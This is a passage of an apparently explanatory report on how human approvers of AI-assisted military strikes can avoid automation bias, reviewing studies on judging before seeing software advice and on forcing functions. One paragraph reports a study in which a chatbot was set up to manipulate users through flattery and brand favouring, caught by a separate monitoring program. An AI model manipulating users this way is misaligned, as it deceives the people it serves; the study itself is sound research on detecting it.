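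Lowering the software's threshold is another way to get a more mixed queue. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that takes pathologists to parts of an image that might contain a tumour, without showing how it classified them. Its designers set the threshold to miss as few tumours as possible, so a pathologist who found nothing in the suggested regions could be fairly sure that the rest of the image had no tumour either.

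This applies only in part to weapons. An extra region takes a pathologist a little time to check, but somebody might mistakenly approve any extra civilian truck in an approval queue. A low threshold is therefore safer while analysts are identifying objects, well before anyone assigns a weapon.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

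According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a Special Operations Command analyst queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

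CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

A judgment-first form would not have helped an officer who had only that report, just as it would not have helped with the wrong database label at Minab. The officer would have written "nuclear components" because the report already contained the machine's answer.

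Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That label fits the analyst, who followed a wrong output, better than it fits the officers further along, who saw a report that looked like any other and may not have known that a chatbot was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

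In the first step of the procedure, every item in the file should therefore be labelled with its origin and with whether software wrote, translated or summarised it. Machine-written conclusions should count as recommendations, no matter who issued the document, and stay hidden until the approver's entry is locked. In the ship case, the approver would have started with the manifest and the intercepts. This is slow. Some approvers also lack the training to read raw signals intelligence, so an analyst who has not seen the chatbot's answer has to interpret it for them.

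Keating reports that Palantir has upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This would do little against a false report in a standard format if the software used that report as a source.

### Information without a recommendation

If all of the software's work is hidden, the approver has only raw material to assess. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of systems that withhold advice until people have made a first decision, because people get no help while they are thinking. They tested an alternative system that supplies information and hints but does not recommend an answer.

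The participants were 32 professional airline pilots in a flight simulator who had to choose an airport when they could not reach their destination. Eight pilots used each of four versions of the system. The baseline version showed a plain table of airports with weather, runway and fuel data once the emergency began. The second added up to three recommended airports. The third made no recommendations but gave continuous hints from normal flight onwards, marking possible problems in yellow and red. The fourth gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

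In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system favoured Hanover, which looked good in the table. But other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and the system did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the system used only the information in the table.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
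|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendation group's difference from the baseline was statistically significant. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that recommendations stopped pilots from thinking of traffic. It is very weak evidence that hints did less harm, because the gap between the hint and recommendation groups was only two pilots. Both pilots in the recommendation group who thought of traffic were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and reasoned for themselves.

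The hints were less neutral than their designers intended, because their colour still conveyed the system's evaluation. Berlin, a good alternative, had a slightly wet runway, which the system marked in red. Many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they knew the wet runway was harmless, and one gave the red marking as the reason for considering Hanover.

Some pilots suggested showing recommendations only after they had made their own decision. One compared this to good cockpit practice, in which the captain lets the first officer speak first, because a first officer who has heard the captain's preferred airport will agree with it.

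These pilots had accurate data, a short list of options and no enemy trying to deceive them. An approver may face decoys and gaps in coverage, and the study does not show how well hints would work under those conditions. But the traffic at Hanover has a close counterpart in targeting. For example, it may be obvious to anyone who knows a town that it is market day, even though that fact is nowhere in the system.

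For the truck, a display of this kind could show the date of each image, the hours without coverage, the distance to the nearest clinic and the market's opening times, in the same plain type. It would have to show the same kinds of facts for every vehicle. If it showed a rocket's range only beside trucks that the software had labelled as launchers, the approver would know the label before writing an assessment.

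## Whether judging first improves the final decision

An approver who writes "goods truck" before seeing the software's label, "rocket launcher", has formed an opinion without the software's influence. That opinion can prevent a bad strike when the label is wrong, but it also makes a correct label harder to accept, because people are slow to give up an answer they have just committed to. Judging first improves the final decision only if the first effect outweighs the second. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from doctors reading medical images. Like approvers, they interpret ambiguous images while software offers an answer, though nobody is trying to deceive them.

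### The pull of advice shown first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) directly tested the effect of judging first with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 dog X-rays and decided which of 33 abnormalities were present. Software gave a confidence score for each abnormality and added a red triangle if the score reached 60 percent. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles together with the X-ray. The other eight answered first, then clicked a button to reveal the scores and triangles, and could revise their answers. The researchers used the majority view of 10 to 13 experts who had read the same X-rays earlier as the correct answers. When selecting X-rays for the study, they favoured those on which the experts had disagreed.

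| | Advice first (11 people) | Judged first (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a finding the software had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the software was right (clearest findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the software was wrong (clearest findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Correct overall | 91% | 90% |
| Called the software useful, share of X-rays | 36% | 17% |

The software alone was right 94 percent of the time, but mostly because it did not flag findings that were absent. Only 52 percent of the findings it flagged were present, so accepting more of its flags was not clearly an improvement.

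The results fit the theory, since those who judged first did a little better when the advice was wrong and a little worse when it was right. But the sample of 19 radiologists is very small. Although they made about 25,000 decisions, each person's decisions resemble each other, so a few unusually sceptical people in the group of eight could have produced the whole difference. The standard error on the 66 percent figure is 4 points, as large as the gap it is meant to show.

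Findings with scores close to 60 percent show a label's effect more clearly. A finding scored at 62 percent got a triangle and one scored at 58 percent did not, although the software's confidence in the two was almost the same. The advice-first group reported 20 percent of the findings just below the line and 48 percent of those just above it. In the judge-first group, the figures were 25 and 40 percent. The researchers' model, which uses all the scores, estimates the jump at 24 points for the advice-first group and 11 for the judge-first group. The judge-first group hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the triangles, so most of its jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. That leaves roughly 13 points as the effect of the triangle. A targeting display that turns an object red at 0.60 and leaves it plain at 0.59 may influence an approver just as much, over an equally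 trivial difference in score.

Seeing the advice first raised acceptance mostly for less serious findings. For flagged findings that needed immediate care, radiologists accepted 67 percent when they saw the advice first and 65 percent when they judged first, compared with 76 and 65 percent for the other flagged findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the critical ones. If approvers do the same because lives depend on the answer, they would gain less from judging first than the averages suggest. But the researchers chose this comparison only after seeing their results, and the radiologists knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

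Judging first seems to help more when the task is to find something rare. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), untrained volunteers searched mammograms for tumours with the help of red boxes that sometimes marked the wrong place or failed to appear. Volunteers missed fewer tumours overall when they searched the image before the boxes appeared than when the boxes came up with the image, and they raised no more false alarms. An approver looking for a clinic near a target has a similar task, because the system may or may not have flagged one. In another of Kunar's experiments, volunteers could choose whether to see the boxes and did so in only 34 percent of trials. If a unit makes the recommendation optional after the first judgment, approvers may often skip it.

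### Averaging and time pressure

People who see a software recommendation often give an answer between it and the one they would have given alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the software's prediction on the screen. In their new estimates, they gave the prediction a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate 0.55, so the new estimates fell near the midpoint between the two.

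Averaging usually reduces error, and the experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells more accurately with the software. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But a common genetic test needs at least 25 percent tumour cells, and an expert who would have said 30 may settle on 22 after seeing a prediction of 15. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert's answer moved across the 25 percent threshold to the same side as the software's. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

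Strike procedures can contain similar limits. Suppose a unit must ask a higher headquarters when it expects ten or more civilian deaths. An approver who would have estimated 14 on their own may see the software's estimate of 4, write 9, and approve the strike without asking anyone. The 9 looks like a reasonable compromise, and nobody reading the log would see that the software's estimate had influenced it.

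A ten-second limit, which applied to half the images, increased the software's influence. The weight on its prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Experts replaced right answers with wrong ones 19 times in 280 both with and without the limit. In those cases, their estimates missed the truth by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it.

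Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether judging first prevents this, because every expert saw the prediction from the start of the assisted round. Nobody repeated the task without the software, so some of the 67 changes reflect ordinary inconsistency. The result suggests that a visible recommendation sways people more when time is short, which is also when a commander will most want to skip the initial assessment. More experienced experts relied on the software less, so an approver with little training in reading imagery may be easier to sway than these doctors were.

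### Why right advice fails to change minds

The eight radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the software's, or about 5 percent of the cases in which they and the software had disagreed. In 47 of the 70 they added a finding the software had flagged, and in 18 they dropped one it had not flagged. They often spent little time looking at the software's answers. Fogliato and colleagues think reopening a finished analysis takes effort that people prefer to avoid.

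The radiologists gave way far less often than the approver, who does so four times in five. In the hypothetical queue of 100 nominations, free revision at the approver's rate led to strikes on 17 of the 20 civilian objects. At the radiologists' rate, the force would strike about 6 of them, but only 61 of the 80 military objects.

Other people revise more. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, had eight radiologists look for prostate cancer in 75 MRI scans. For each scan, the radiologists gave a diagnosis, saw the software's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. Across all eight, there were 181 disagreements with the software, and they revised 37, or 20 percent. Biopsies had established which patients had cancer, so the researchers could tell good revisions from bad ones:

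| | Revised to match the software | Kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Software right (109 disagreements) | 29 | 80 |
| Software wrong (72 disagreements) | 8 | 64 |

These radiologists had some ability to tell good advice from bad, accepting 27 percent of the right advice and 11 percent of the wrong. But they rejected right advice 80 times and accepted wrong advice only 8 times, so keeping to their own judgment caused far more errors than deferring did. Individuals also differed widely, with one radiologist deferring in six of eight disagreements and another in two of 23.

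The West Point cadets, who also answered first, were probably more willing to change their answers than the veterinary radiologists. By a rough estimate, they changed about half of their wrong answers when the advice was right, and about 10 percent of their right answers when the advice was wrong. The cadets had spent at most ten seconds on each aircraft, while the radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and minutes to spend on each image. People may find it harder to give up an answer that took them more work. If so, a thorough first assessment that includes confidence levels and deciding features could make approvers more careful but also less willing to change their minds.

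Judging first may also make people less willing to ask for help. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the software had not flagged, those who saw the advice first wanted a colleague's opinion in 22 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for those who judged first. The groups were too small for a firm conclusion, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. Still, a unit should not let the approver decide whether a disagreement needs a second look, because someone who has just committed to an answer may be the least likely to think it does.

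### Overall accuracy and time

Because the two effects work against each other, the order has made little difference to average accuracy. The veterinary radiologists were right 91 percent of the time when they saw the advice first and 90 percent when they judged first.

Chen and colleagues ran a second study with the same eight doctors, at least 30 days after the first, in which the software's answer was on the screen from the start. On the 50 scans that both studies used, the doctors were right 65.7 percent of the time when they judged first and 64.7 percent when they saw the advice first. This comparison does not isolate the effect of order, because before the second study the researchers also told each doctor how well that doctor and the software had done. Neither the feedback nor the change of order made a significant difference. In both studies, the doctors would have done better on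 average by always accepting the software's answer.

The largest experiment found a small advantage for judging first. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, or whether borrowers would default. The experiment had 1,156 participants for defendants and 732 for loans, divided among six versions of the task. Each prediction earned a score of

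1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A person who gave a 30 percent chance of default to a borrower who repaid would score 0.91.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's prediction shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first: initial answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Own prediction first: final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
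| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Participants did 1.0 percent better on defendants and 1.4 percent better on loans when they judged first than when they saw the algorithm's advice immediately, differences that are statistically significant but very small. Most of the improvement over working without the algorithm was already present in their initial answers, before they saw its prediction for that person. Green and Chen conclude that participants learned from comparing their earlier answers with the algorithm's, which improved their initial answers on later cases. Approvers could learn in the same way, but they would also pick up the software's mistakes, because they rarely find out what was under a truck's cover.

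Judging first also reduced a racial difference in how participants departed from the algorithm's predictions. Participants who saw the prediction at once tended to rate Black defendants as higher risk than the algorithm did and white defendants as lower risk, with a gap of 2.3 percentage points between Black and white defendants. The gap was 0.6 points among participants who made their own prediction first. This suggests that people are more willing to correct a machine in one direction for some groups than for others. An approver might likewise be more willing to raise a machine's estimate of threat for young men in an area known for fighters, though no experiment on strike approval has shown this.

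Two online experiments from 2021, both cited by Fogliato and colleagues, had different results. In one, led by Fogliato, judging first changed neither how much the advice influenced participants nor how accurate they were. The participants were members of the public making predictions from a short written profile, so the result is weak evidence about experts. In the other, by Buçinca and colleagues, judging first reduced reliance on wrong advice.

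The evidence on time conflicts too. Median times in the veterinary study were 139 and 152 seconds per image. The paper doesn't make clear which group took longer, although its usual order of reporting suggests that it was the group who saw the advice first. The averages were nearly identical, at 189 and 191 seconds. But the fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute per image and the slowest more than six, so a study this size could easily have missed a real difference of a minute. In the prostate studies, the median was 145 seconds when doctors judged first and 116 when they did not, though they had also had more practice by the second study. A unit should plan for some extra time and for complaints. On a seven-point scale, the veterinary radiologists who judged first rated the software 2.5 for making them faster, while the other group rated it 4.2.

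### Mammography software as a second reader

In medicine, judging first was once a condition of using a computer aid. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker M1000, a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998), the program was to bring these areas to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading was complete. It was a second reader, meant to catch what the radiologist had overlooked.

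Use of this kind of software with digital screening mammograms in the United States rose from 5 percent in 2003 to 83 percent in 2012, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that over 92 percent of American facilities offering digital mammography had it by 2016.

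Nobody seems to have published a count of how often radiologists kept to the required order in ordinary clinics. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* says that they "generally" review the marks after making their own interpretation, but does not measure how often they do. A busy radiologist could open the marks early despite a rule on the product label. A targeting system can prevent this by withholding the recommendation until the approver's entry is locked, though the approver could still type something quickly to get past the form.

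Even radiologists who read the image before seeing the software's marks may look less carefully, because they know the software will check after them. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers who expected marks later examined less of the image on their first pass than readers who had no software. The same could happen to an approver who expects the software to find whatever they miss. Their first judgment would still be recorded before the recommendation appeared, but it would be worse than that of an approver working alone.

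The software did not clearly improve screening. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* describes a large 2011 study in which the software led to more false alarms without a significant rise in cancers detected. It also describes a later study, by some of the same researchers, with better results. Both studies looked at the effect of having the software, so they cannot show whether a different order would have worked better.

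One difficulty was the number of false marks the software made. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4 percent of the marks they saw. The software still increased the number of cancers found in that study by 19.5 percent, while the share of women called back for more tests rose from 6.5 to 7.7 percent. But people who reject nearly every mark will sometimes reject a correct one. In a British trial called CADET II, readers using the software called back 160 of 201 women who had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports that the software had correctly marked 16 of the 41 they missed. Readers may have dismissed some of these marks because they had committed to a first reading, and others because they were used to dismissing false marks.

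Eugenio Alberdi, a researcher at City University London, told AuntMinnieEurope (*CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*) that when computer-aided detection (CAD) software placed no marks on a scan, readers became less likely to call the patient back, whether or not she had cancer. In targeting, an approver who suspects that a building is a clinic may likewise drop the suspicion when the system shows no protected site there. Having the approver record a judgment first prevents this only if the unit treats the recorded suspicion as a disagreement that someone must resolve.

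In a Spanish breast-screening study, radiologists decided whether to call each patient back before they saw the software's marks. For each patient called back, they then recorded whether they had found the problem alone, whether they and the software had both found it, or whether the software had changed their mind, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD with single reader works for breast screening, Spanish say*. A targeting unit that kept the same record in every strike file could count how often the machine turned a "no" into a "yes".

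Newer products have dropped the unaided reading. Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA device clearances, describes MammoScreen as a "concurrent reading aid", so radiologists may see its marks and suspicion scores while they read. Innolitics' *PowerLook® Tomo Detection Software* describes another breast-imaging program intended for use in the same way.

### Gains and losses in numbers

Five quantities determine how often a person who judges first ends up with the right answer:

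- *p*, the share of cases in which the machine is right
- *a*, the share of those cases in which the operator alone would also be right
- *b*, the share of the remaining cases in which the operator alone would be right
- *r*, the share of right advice that the operator accepts after first disagreeing with it
- *w*, the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts after first disagreeing with it

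For a yes-or-no question, final accuracy is then

p × [a + (1 − a) × r] + (1 − p) × b × (1 − w)

The part in square brackets is the operator's accuracy when the machine is right, which combines the answers that were right from the start with the mistakes that advice corrects. The last part covers cases where the machine is wrong and counts only the right answers that the operator keeps. The formula assumes that nobody abandons an answer the machine agrees with. For the first prostate study, it gives 66.7 percent. The measured figure was 66.2 percent because one radiologist abandoned such an answer three times.

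As a hypothetical case, suppose the machine is right 94 percent of the time, as it was on the dog X-rays. Operators working alone would be right in 85 percent of those cases and 60 percent of the rest, or 83.5 percent overall. If they revise 5 percent of their disagreements, their accuracy rises to 85.75 percent when the machine is right and falls to 57 percent when it is wrong:

0.94 × 0.8575 + 0.06 × 0.57 = 0.84

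If they instead accept 60 percent of the right advice and 20 percent of the wrong advice, the two figures become 94 and 48 percent:

0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.48 = 0.91

The more flexible operators are right more often, but they catch only 48 percent of the machine's errors, compared with 57 percent for the stubborn ones. Suppose the software nominates 1,000 objects for a strike, 940 military and 60 civilian, and the force strikes every object the operator finally judges to be military. The table also includes the revision rates from the prostate study and the rough rates for the cadets. Both come from other tasks, so they show only how much the result depends on revision.

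| How operators treat disagreements | Military objects struck, of 940 | Civilian objects struck, of 60 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every recommendation | 940 | 60 | 94.0% |
| Never revise | 799 | 24 | 83.5% |
| Revise 5% | 806 | 26 | 84.0% |
| Accept 27% of right advice, 11% of wrong (prostate study) | 837 | 28 | 86.9% |
| Accept 50% of right advice, 10% of wrong (cadets) | 870 | 28 | 90.2% |
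| Accept 60% of right advice, 20% of wrong | 884 | 31 | 91.2% |

Operators who accept every recommendation have the highest overall accuracy, but they also strike all 60 civilian objects. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of an approval procedure, because a unit with no approver would score best on it.

### Which error matters more in a strike

In the most flexible row, the force strikes about 78 more military objects and 5 more civilian ones than at 5 percent revision, or roughly 14 more military objects for each additional civilian one. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the objects are. Hitting one occupied house might be justified if the 14 military objects were launchers about to fire on a city, but not if they were empty trucks that the force could find again the next day. The law still requires a judgment about each strike.

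The force strikes far fewer additional military objects for each additional civilian one as the software becomes less accurate. If 80 percent of nominations are right and the operators behave as before, the ratio is less than 4 to 1. At 60 percent, the figure for Maven's identifications in 2024, it is about 1.4 to 1. The 94 percent is probably too high for a list of nominations, because a nomination is more like a red triangle on an X-ray than like the software's average answer, and only about half of the triangles were right.

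Sticking to a first judgment is also much more dangerous when the machine correctly warns against a strike than when it correctly identifies a target. An approver who writes "launcher" and then dismisses a correct warning that the truck belongs to an aid agency may kill people, whereas one who dismisses a correct label of "launcher" usually only misses a target. The radiologists' 5 percent revision rate would be disastrous for such warnings.

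A unit should therefore let an approver change "military" to "civilian" or "cannot tell" at any time, based on the machine's recommendation alone and without justifying the change. Changing "civilian" to "military" should require evidence the approver had not seen when making the first entry, such as footage from another drone pass, because the machine's label and score add nothing the approver can check. This rule suits strikes that can wait, but not a crew facing what may be an incoming missile.

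## Interrupting quick acceptance when the recommendation is already visible

In a judgment-first workflow, the approver must see the evidence before the recommendation, but in some strikes this isn't possible. A drone feed may arrive with a red box and the word "launcher" already on it. Another unit may radio in a target under a name that already includes a conclusion about what it is. A red symbol on the display may be the only way a ship's crew learns that something is approaching.

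Sometimes the recommendation is visible only because the software shows it by default. If the software draws its boxes as a separate layer over the video, a programmer can add a switch that hides them. If the label has to stay, a unit can still use a cognitive forcing function to make the approver stop between reading the label and consenting.

### From emergency medicine to software

The idea comes from medicine, where Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, published an article on cognitive forcing strategies in 2003. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*, explain that doctors' misdiagnoses come more often from bias or from putting information together badly than from a lack of knowledge. Courses can warn doctors about these mistakes in advance, while a forcing function acts during the decision, for instance by making a doctor who has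 found one fracture look for a second before closing the file. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which such steps improved diagnosis more than training did.

For an approver looking at a truck that the software has already labelled a launcher, a forcing function could take five forms:

| Step | What the approver does | What it should prevent | How people get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced wait | Watches the video for 30 seconds before the consent button works | Consenting by reflex | Open several files at once, so the waits overlap |
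| Advice on request | Clicks to see the software's score and reasons | Relying on the score before looking at the truck | Click immediately every time |
| Checklist of features | Looks for a tube, stabilising legs and people unloading | Accepting the label without examining the object | Tick whatever a launcher would have |
| Written objection | Writes why the software might be wrong | Overlooking other explanations | Type "poor image quality" every time |
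| Partial explanation | Sees part of the software's evidence and works out the rest | Accepting a finished argument | Ignore the evidence and go by the label |

A unit can make empty answers harder to give, although detecting them requires separate tests. The checklist could require the approver to click on the stabilising legs in the image, which is impossible if there are none. It should also include questions about features that count against the label, such as sacks of vegetables. Each step takes time, and even a 30-second wait adds more than eight hours of work across 1,000 nominations.

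### The experiment with meals

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers in the United States. The workers saw photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a substitute with a similar flavour. Simulated software suggested an answer, which was wrong on a quarter of the scored questions.

In the ordinary versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the first forcing design, workers had to click a button to see them. In the second, workers answered before seeing them and could then revise. In the third, workers waited 30 seconds and saw a message that the AI was processing the image. The table covers only the choice of the ingredient to remove.

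| | No software | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the software was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the software was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs cut acceptance of wrong suggestions by a quarter, but workers with no software still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy was practically the same with forcing as without it, apparently because workers also used right suggestions a little less (last row, calculated from the first two). On these rough figures, forcing raises accuracy only if the software is right less than about 79 percent of the time. It would raise accuracy by about 5 points if the software were right 60 percent of the time, the 2024 figure for Maven, and lower it by about 4 points at 94 percent.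 The meal task is too different from targeting for a unit to rely on these numbers, but the unit can do the same calculation with its own.

All three designs in the experiment initially hid the recommendation, so none of them tested what happens when someone has already read it. The results also did not differ significantly between the designs. They therefore support hiding or delaying a recommendation, but provide little evidence about the effect of a pause when the approver can already see it.

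Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. The average rating for wanting to use the system again fell only from 3.78 to 3.62, which could be chance. But across all the designs, workers tended to handle wrong suggestions best with the systems they liked and trusted least. A unit that chose the display its approvers preferred could end up with the one on which they catch the fewest errors. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, says in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published by Communications of the ACM, that professionals in high-stakes fields may put up with more friction than consumers do. That is plausible for approvers, though nobody seems to have measured it.

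Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, the degree to which a person enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more, but the difference depended on the part of the task. When the software was wrong, forcing raised correct choices of the ingredient to remove by similar amounts, from 8 to 29 percent in the high group and from 9 to 26 percent in the low group. On the full task, which included finding the best substitute, the high group improved from 2 to 11 percent and the low group from 3 to 6 percent, and only the high group's gain was statistically significant.

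People with a high need for cognition were also the ones who disliked the forcing designs, so the approvers who benefit most might be the first to complain. Selecting approvers with a personality questionnaire on this evidence would be a mistake, because Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people with high and low need for cognition who judged loan applications with AI help.

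### Asking the approver a question

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested interrupting people after they had seen the machine's answer. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council minutes. For each task, an AI had already produced a plan and a draft, and the researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans. Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready both were for use. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave a final rating and written feedback.

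People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed". The experiment therefore suggests that looking for assumptions works better than answering the what-if question, but it doesn't show that either works better than having no question at all.

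A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the evidence even less clear. In it, people who looked for assumptions had about half the odds of assessing the plan correctly compared with people who got no question. But the analysis also reverses two of the raw results: participants do better on plans with errors than on sound ones, and the four groups rank in exactly the opposite order. The researchers may therefore have coded right answers as wrong ones. If they did, the analysis would favour the assumptions question even over no question. Until this is resolved, the analysis is weak support for adding the question to an approval form.

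The interviews that Ghosh and colleagues held with 12 other people are more useful for design. To answer either question, participants often went back to source material they had skimmed or skipped, and an approver needs to go back to the video in the same way. For the truck, a good question would be "What has to be true for this label to be right?" One answer is that the long shape under the cover must be a single rigid tube, and the approver can check that. In the writing experiment, an AI wrote the multiple-choice answers for this exercise. On an approval form, those answers would be another machine output, and the approver could pick a sensible one without looking at the truck.

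Asking people directly why the machine might be wrong is less well supported than its reputation suggests. Ghosh and colleagues credit Buçinca's team with testing this question, but none of the team's three designs included it.

Requiring a written reply may also add nothing to a plain warning. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot set up to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and warned some participants when it detected manipulation. Participants went along with the chatbot in 71.7 percent of decisions without warnings, 53.7 percent with a plain warning, and 63.0 percent with a warning that required a written reply. The last figure did not differ significantly from either of the others. The groups, of 30 people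 each, were too small to show that requiring a reply does harm, but the results give no reason to require one.

The plain warning appeared only when a second program had found something, which gave it an advantage over a form on every target. People stop noticing warnings they see all the time. Changing a warning's appearance slows this, according to research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, though it doesn't stop it. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to AI in decisions, links some forcing functions to "alert fatigue" among physicians and notes that these functions may even make automation bias worse.

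Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest forcing functions for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A targeting unit could reserve them for files with an old image, a single source or a low confidence score. A low score alone is a poor trigger, since the software can give a wrong recommendation a high score.

The trigger must also do more than show an alert, since officials can ignore alerts, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an earlier computer-security experiment in which people were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision when the interface temporarily blocked a risky action. On an approval screen, the consent button could stay inactive until the approver has opened an image taken after a set date. This is harder to get past than a text box, which an approver could fill in with "poor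 image quality".

### When more thought does not help

Forcing an approver to think helps only if thinking reveals the error. Vejandla and colleagues tested three forcing designs in 2026 on 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with advice from a biased AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that none of the designs reduced the bias the advice introduced, and that they failed especially among people with a low need for cognition.

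This task is closer to approving a strike than choosing ingredients is. A person can find the bread or rice by looking at the photograph again. But a description of a distressed stranger may not show whether he will become violent, however long a person thinks about it. This may be one reason for the failure, though the experiment did not test it. An approver looking at the warehouse from above has much the same problem.

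An earlier experiment on similar emergencies changed the wording of the advice and had more success. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Participants' decisions became biased when a biased AI told them what to do, but stayed unbiased when it only flagged a risk.

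A targeting display that cannot hide its output could apply this by showing "long object under cover" instead of "launcher" and by not proposing a strike. That wording is still a recommendation in the sense used here, because it directs the approver's attention. The hotline experiment measured bias by race and religion, so it does not show that descriptive wording would help approvers catch a mislabelled truck.

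### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. They reject the idea that people accept wrong advice because of an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. On this view, someone who accepts a label without checking it may have made a reasonable choice about effort, and the way to change that choice is to make checking easier or more worthwhile.

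They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and had to say which one was real, with help from simulated software that was right 80 percent of the time. The mazes ranged from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50, and the largest were tedious to solve by eye. In some versions the software also drew its route through the maze. If its answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so the participant could find the mistake by following it. In other versions the software gave the route in words, such as "left, up, right", which took much more work to check.

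The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money on offer all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explanations reduced this error only when checking them took less effort than solving the maze alone. This could be why explanations failed to help in many earlier experiments. A list of reasons for calling an object a launcher saves no work if the approver still has to watch the whole video to check them.

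The two views differ on partial explanations. A designer who believes in forcing leaves out part of the explanation so that the user has to think. For Vasconcelos and colleagues, the omission should make checking take more effort. Sander de Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations in 2025, in studies with 264 and 210 participants. People who saw part of the AI's solution relied on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that seeing the complete solution worked better still. Ghosh and colleagues view such designs more favourably, saying they can reduce overreliance and sometimes help people learn without lowering accuracy. For a single strike, though, the comparison with the complete solution matters most, and it favours making checking easy.

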